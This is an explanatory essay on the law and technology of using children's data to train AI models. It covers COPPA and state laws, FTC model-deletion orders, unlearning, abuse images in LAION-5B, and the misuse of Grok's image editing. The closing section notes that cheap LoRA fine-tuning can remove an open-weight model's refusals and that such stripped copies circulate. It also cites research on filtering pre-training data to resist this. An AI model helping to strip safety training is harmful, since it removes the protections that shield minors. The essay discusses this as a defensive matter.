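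Safety is a better basis, because a self-harm classifier trained only on adults' messages could easily miss signs of self-harm in the way teenagers write. That is one reason to want real teenage chats like those in YouthSafe, though the operator would still have to explain why synthetic conversations wouldn't do. The safety exception also suits a classifier better than the chatbot's own model, because the classifier only looks for self-harm. A chatbot trained on the girl's messages for safety reasons uses the same weights for unrelated tasks, such as writing advertising copy.

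Section 21813 protects everyone under 18 and has no exception for parental consent. It may not cover conversations from which the operator has removed all identifying details, because it uses the definition of personal information in California's general privacy law, which excludes such data. But making a long chat anonymous is harder than removing a name, because a girl who mentions a divorce, a swimming club and a maths teacher may still be recognisable to anyone at her school.

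Operators that skip age checks by giving every user the child protections must also apply the duties in this section to every user. A homework app that rents its model and trains nothing would lose very little, but a laboratory that trains on its users' chats would lose most of its adult data along with the children's data. That gives the laboratory a strong reason to check ages.

Only public prosecutors can sue over breaches of section 21813. However, the child safety audits must describe the larger operators' controls for complying with that section, so outsiders will get some view of how those operators handle data.

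### Sorting the data before training

An operator can keep children's chats out of future training without changing any existing model. It marks the accounts that seem to belong to minors, and the program that collects training data skips them. Chats from minors whom the age check misses would still be collected. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, the strict threshold left 5 minors among the 815 accounts in the adult version, so minors would hold 0.6% of the accounts used for training. The looser threshold left 20 among 902, or 2.2%.

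An operator doesn't have to use the same threshold for excluding accounts from training data as for moving them into a teen version. An adult whom ChatGPT moves into the teen version by mistake will notice and may have to take a selfie to prove his age. If OpenAI merely leaves his chats out of its training data, he is unaffected and OpenAI loses only a little data. It would therefore make sense to exclude every account with even weak signs of a young user, including many that stay in the adult version.

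Age estimates can improve as an account builds up a history, so an operator could also hold new chats for a few months before training on them, then discard those from accounts that have since moved to the teen version. The operator would have to weigh this against the loss of privacy from storing everyone's chats for longer.

### The federal rule for children under 13

Federal law relies much more on parents. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services directed to children under 13 and operators that actually know they are collecting data from a child that young. They must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing the child's information. Parents can later have the information deleted and forbid its further use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the law, amended its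 rules in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) is strictest when one company passes a child's data to another for training. For example, a homework app for ten-year-olds might rent its model from a laboratory. The app has to send each question to the laboratory to get an answer, so that disclosure is part of the service. If the laboratory also wants to train on the questions, the FTC considers this "not integral". The app then needs a separate consent from the parent and can't turn the child away if the parent refuses. Many small companies will probably find it easier to choose a supplier that promises not to train on their users' data.

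A company that trains its own model faces a looser rule. The FTC's 2024 proposal would have barred companies from keeping children's data for any "secondary purpose". An advertising trade group asked whether improving a product counted as one, and the FTC dropped the phrase. It said a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, if its public notice lists each one with a business need and a deletion date. Training a model would presumably count as improving the service. A parent who objects only to the training may then have to accept it or keep the child off the service, because the separate consent covers only disclosure to third parties.

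A service can record a child's spoken request without parental consent if it deletes the audio immediately after responding, so it has no recording to train on.

The rule also forbids keeping a child's data indefinitely, but a conversation used in training can affect a model long after the company has deleted the text. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) points out that the FTC did not explain how the deletion rules apply to training data, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after the data has been used to train a model. The FTC also did not explain whether its consent requirement covers training on data collected before the change. Each violation could cost a company up to $53,088 in 2025.

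China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services also barred providers from training on users' conversations or sensitive personal information unless the user separately agreed or another law allowed it. The draft required a special mode for minors and a guardian's consent before a service offered them emotional companionship. A provider could build the minors' mode around an existing model, but would have to apply the training restriction when preparing data for its next model.

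### Why deleting a conversation doesn't change the model

In the simplest form of training, each batch of text changes the weights according to

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* × ∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *w*ₜ).

Here *w*ₜ stands for the weights before the step and *x*ₜ for the text. *L* measures the model's errors on that text, ∇*L* shows how those errors change with each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. If the girl's conversation is part of *x*ₜ, it shifts the weights slightly. Every later change to the weights then depends partly on her conversation, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an engineer can't just look up her contribution at the end and subtract it.

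To remove her conversation exactly, the developer has to go back to a copy of the weights saved before the conversation entered training and repeat the later steps without it. If the developer used her chats only in post-training, it can keep the base model and redo post-training. If they were in the pre-training data, it may have to repeat much of a run like the one that took 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger gpt-oss model.

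Machine unlearning, which costs less than retraining from scratch, trains a finished model further until it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. This changes the weights, so it counts as a model-level change. It is hard to verify that the information has been removed rather than made difficult to extract. Making it difficult to extract may satisfy a parent who only wants her daughter's story not to surface, but it may not satisfy a regulator whose complaint is that the company profited from the data.

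### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also require a company to delete the whole model, as the FTC has done several times. An early case involved Everalbum, a photo app which the FTC said had misled users about its facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* describes a proposed settlement that required the company to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them.

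The first order to delete algorithms in a COPPA case came in March 2022, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. It concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The government charged WW and Kurbo with improperly collecting health information and other data from children as young as eight. They agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete, within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with that data. They also had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

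The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggested that model deletion might become a standard penalty, because the Kurbo settlement required it even though algorithms were not the main issue in the case.

Destroying models did not become an automatic remedy. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant, which kept children's recordings indefinitely. When parents asked for deletion, Amazon removed some files but kept written transcripts. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and the FTC noted that their recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. An FTC official said that COPPA did not allow companies to keep children's data forever, "certainly not to train their algorithms". The main remedy bars Amazon from using data to create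 or improve products after a customer has asked for its deletion. The FTC's explanation of the settlement mentions no requirement to destroy existing models.

The difference matters for a large chatbot because, under the Kurbo wording, one child's conversation among billions of documents would be enough to require destroying the whole model. A regulator would probably hesitate to order that for a model that a billion people use, and might settle for an Alexa-style limit on future training. Deletion is a more realistic threat to a small companion app that has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its users' chats. The developer could delete the fine-tuned version, return to the original weights and have the app running again the same day.

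Deletion can also affect a company that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. In April 2026 the facial-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The users were not children, but a laboratory could be in the same position if a children's app sent it data without the right consent.

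OpenAI now faces claims of this kind. A proposed class action was filed in a California federal court on 13 October 2026 on behalf of a mother and her two children. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, it alleges that the company took "vast amounts" of sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and trained its models on it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued the next day also accuse the company of failing to take proper steps to find out which users were children. By the time a court rules, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it was using in October. The plaintiffs would then need to know whether it had trained the newer models on the same chats.

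### What New York's deletion power covers

The Associated Press reported that penalties under New York's new law could include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data. The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lets the attorney general seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". A New York court can therefore order the deletion of a model, but only if the attorney general shows that the operator obtained the training data unlawfully.

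That could be difficult, because S9051B mostly regulates what a chatbot says to minors and contains no general rule about which conversations an operator may collect. The case for deletion might be strongest if a chatbot asked a fourteen-year-old unsolicited questions about her feelings, which the law forbids, and the operator then trained on her answers, because it would have obtained them through the violation itself. Deletion might also be possible if an operator trained a face-recognition model on selfies from its age checks. The law bans using those selfies for anything except the age check, but the operator could argue that it obtained them lawfully and only misused them later.

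LaCasse reports that Governor Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The law's text is narrower, because its twelve-hour limit applies to using such information in a conversation. An operator that stored the information or trained on it would not clearly break this rule unless the chatbot later used it when talking to the minor.

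California's Adam's Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction and lets the court grant any other relief it considers proper. A court could therefore order a model deleted under this law too, but the attorney general would have to argue for that order because the text does not mention deleting models.

### Abuse images in training data

Many chatbots now generate pictures as well as text, which raises a more serious problem with training data. A photograph of child sexual abuse records a crime against a real child, and each new copy violates that child again. Possessing such a photograph is illegal in most countries. A developer that collects these images therefore does harm before its model produces anything, and even a perfect output filter could not undo that harm.

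LAION-5B, a public list of over five billion links to captioned images, accidentally included links to child abuse images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 suspected abuse images through the list, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Developers had trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It cleaned the list partly by comparing the links with child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse material, a method that can't find unreported images.

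An image generator may be able to produce child sexual abuse material even if its training data contained none, because it can combine things it learned separately, such as ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography. In April 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies made voluntary "Safety by Design" commitments, which the child-protection non-profit Thorn had developed with the organisation All Tech Is Human. The companies promised to look for abuse material in their training data and remove it, and to address the risk of training image generators on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. A developer can keep the second promise only when it chooses its training data, though a filter on finished images is still useful for catching abuse material that the model produces anyway.

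British legislation deals with the models themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Someone could commit this offence without generating any images, so a filter on the tool's output would not be a defence. An ordinary chatbot with poor safeguards isn't designed for that purpose, but a copy fine-tuned for it would be.

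Safety testers would normally check whether a model can produce child abuse images by asking it to, but generating one would be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations run such tests under strict conditions. Without such an exception, a developer has to infer the risk from indirect evidence, such as whether the model can generate adult nudity and realistic children separately.

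### Restrictions that arrive after the images

In January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in sexualised poses or very little clothing. Some of them were children. X first limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Within about a week, it said it would also stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis.

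Both restrictions could work without retraining. The subscription requirement was a poor safeguard because a subscriber can upload a classmate's photo as easily as anyone else, though payment records make culprits easier to trace. The ban on revealing edits targeted the harm directly. But neither restriction could recall pictures that people had already saved or shared, and retraining Grok could not have done so either. The case therefore supports testing image features before release more than it supports changing the model.

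### When anyone can alter the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't add a filter after release to copies that other people run, because its system layer stays on its own computers. It can publish a guard model alongside the open-weight model, as OpenAI has, but it can't make anyone use it. It also couldn't fully obey an order to delete the open-weight model, because it can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

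Protections trained into a model's weights remain when the weights are released. They mostly help when the person running the model is careless rather than hostile. If a developer with no safety staff builds a companion app on an unaltered open-weight model, a fifteen-year-old who asks it for a method of self-harm will probably still get a refusal. For a teenager who runs the model on her own laptop, the training may be her only protection, since no company checks her age or alerts a parent.

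Further training can remove a model's refusals. LoRA, the inexpensive method used to fine-tune the small model KIDLlama for children, works just as well for making a model less safe. If one user in 100,000 removes the refusals and publishes the result, the other 99,999 can download it. OpenCharacter, one of the services that attracted users from Character.AI, let people connect models of this kind.

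Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training seems to last longer, because anyone who wants the ability must teach it to the model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pre-training data of small language models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than models with ordinary safeguards, and the filtering had little effect on their performance in unrelated subjects. They could still use the dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

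Leaving material out of training data addresses some risks to children much better than others. If a developer left pornography out of an image generator's training data, anyone who wanted to restore the ability would have to find the images and train on them. That would put off a curious teenager, but an offender who already collects abuse images has the material he needs. Filtering would also do very little about emotional dependence. A model learns to write "I'm always here for you" from novels, letters and advice columns, and removing all affectionate language from its training data would make it bad at comforting anyone.
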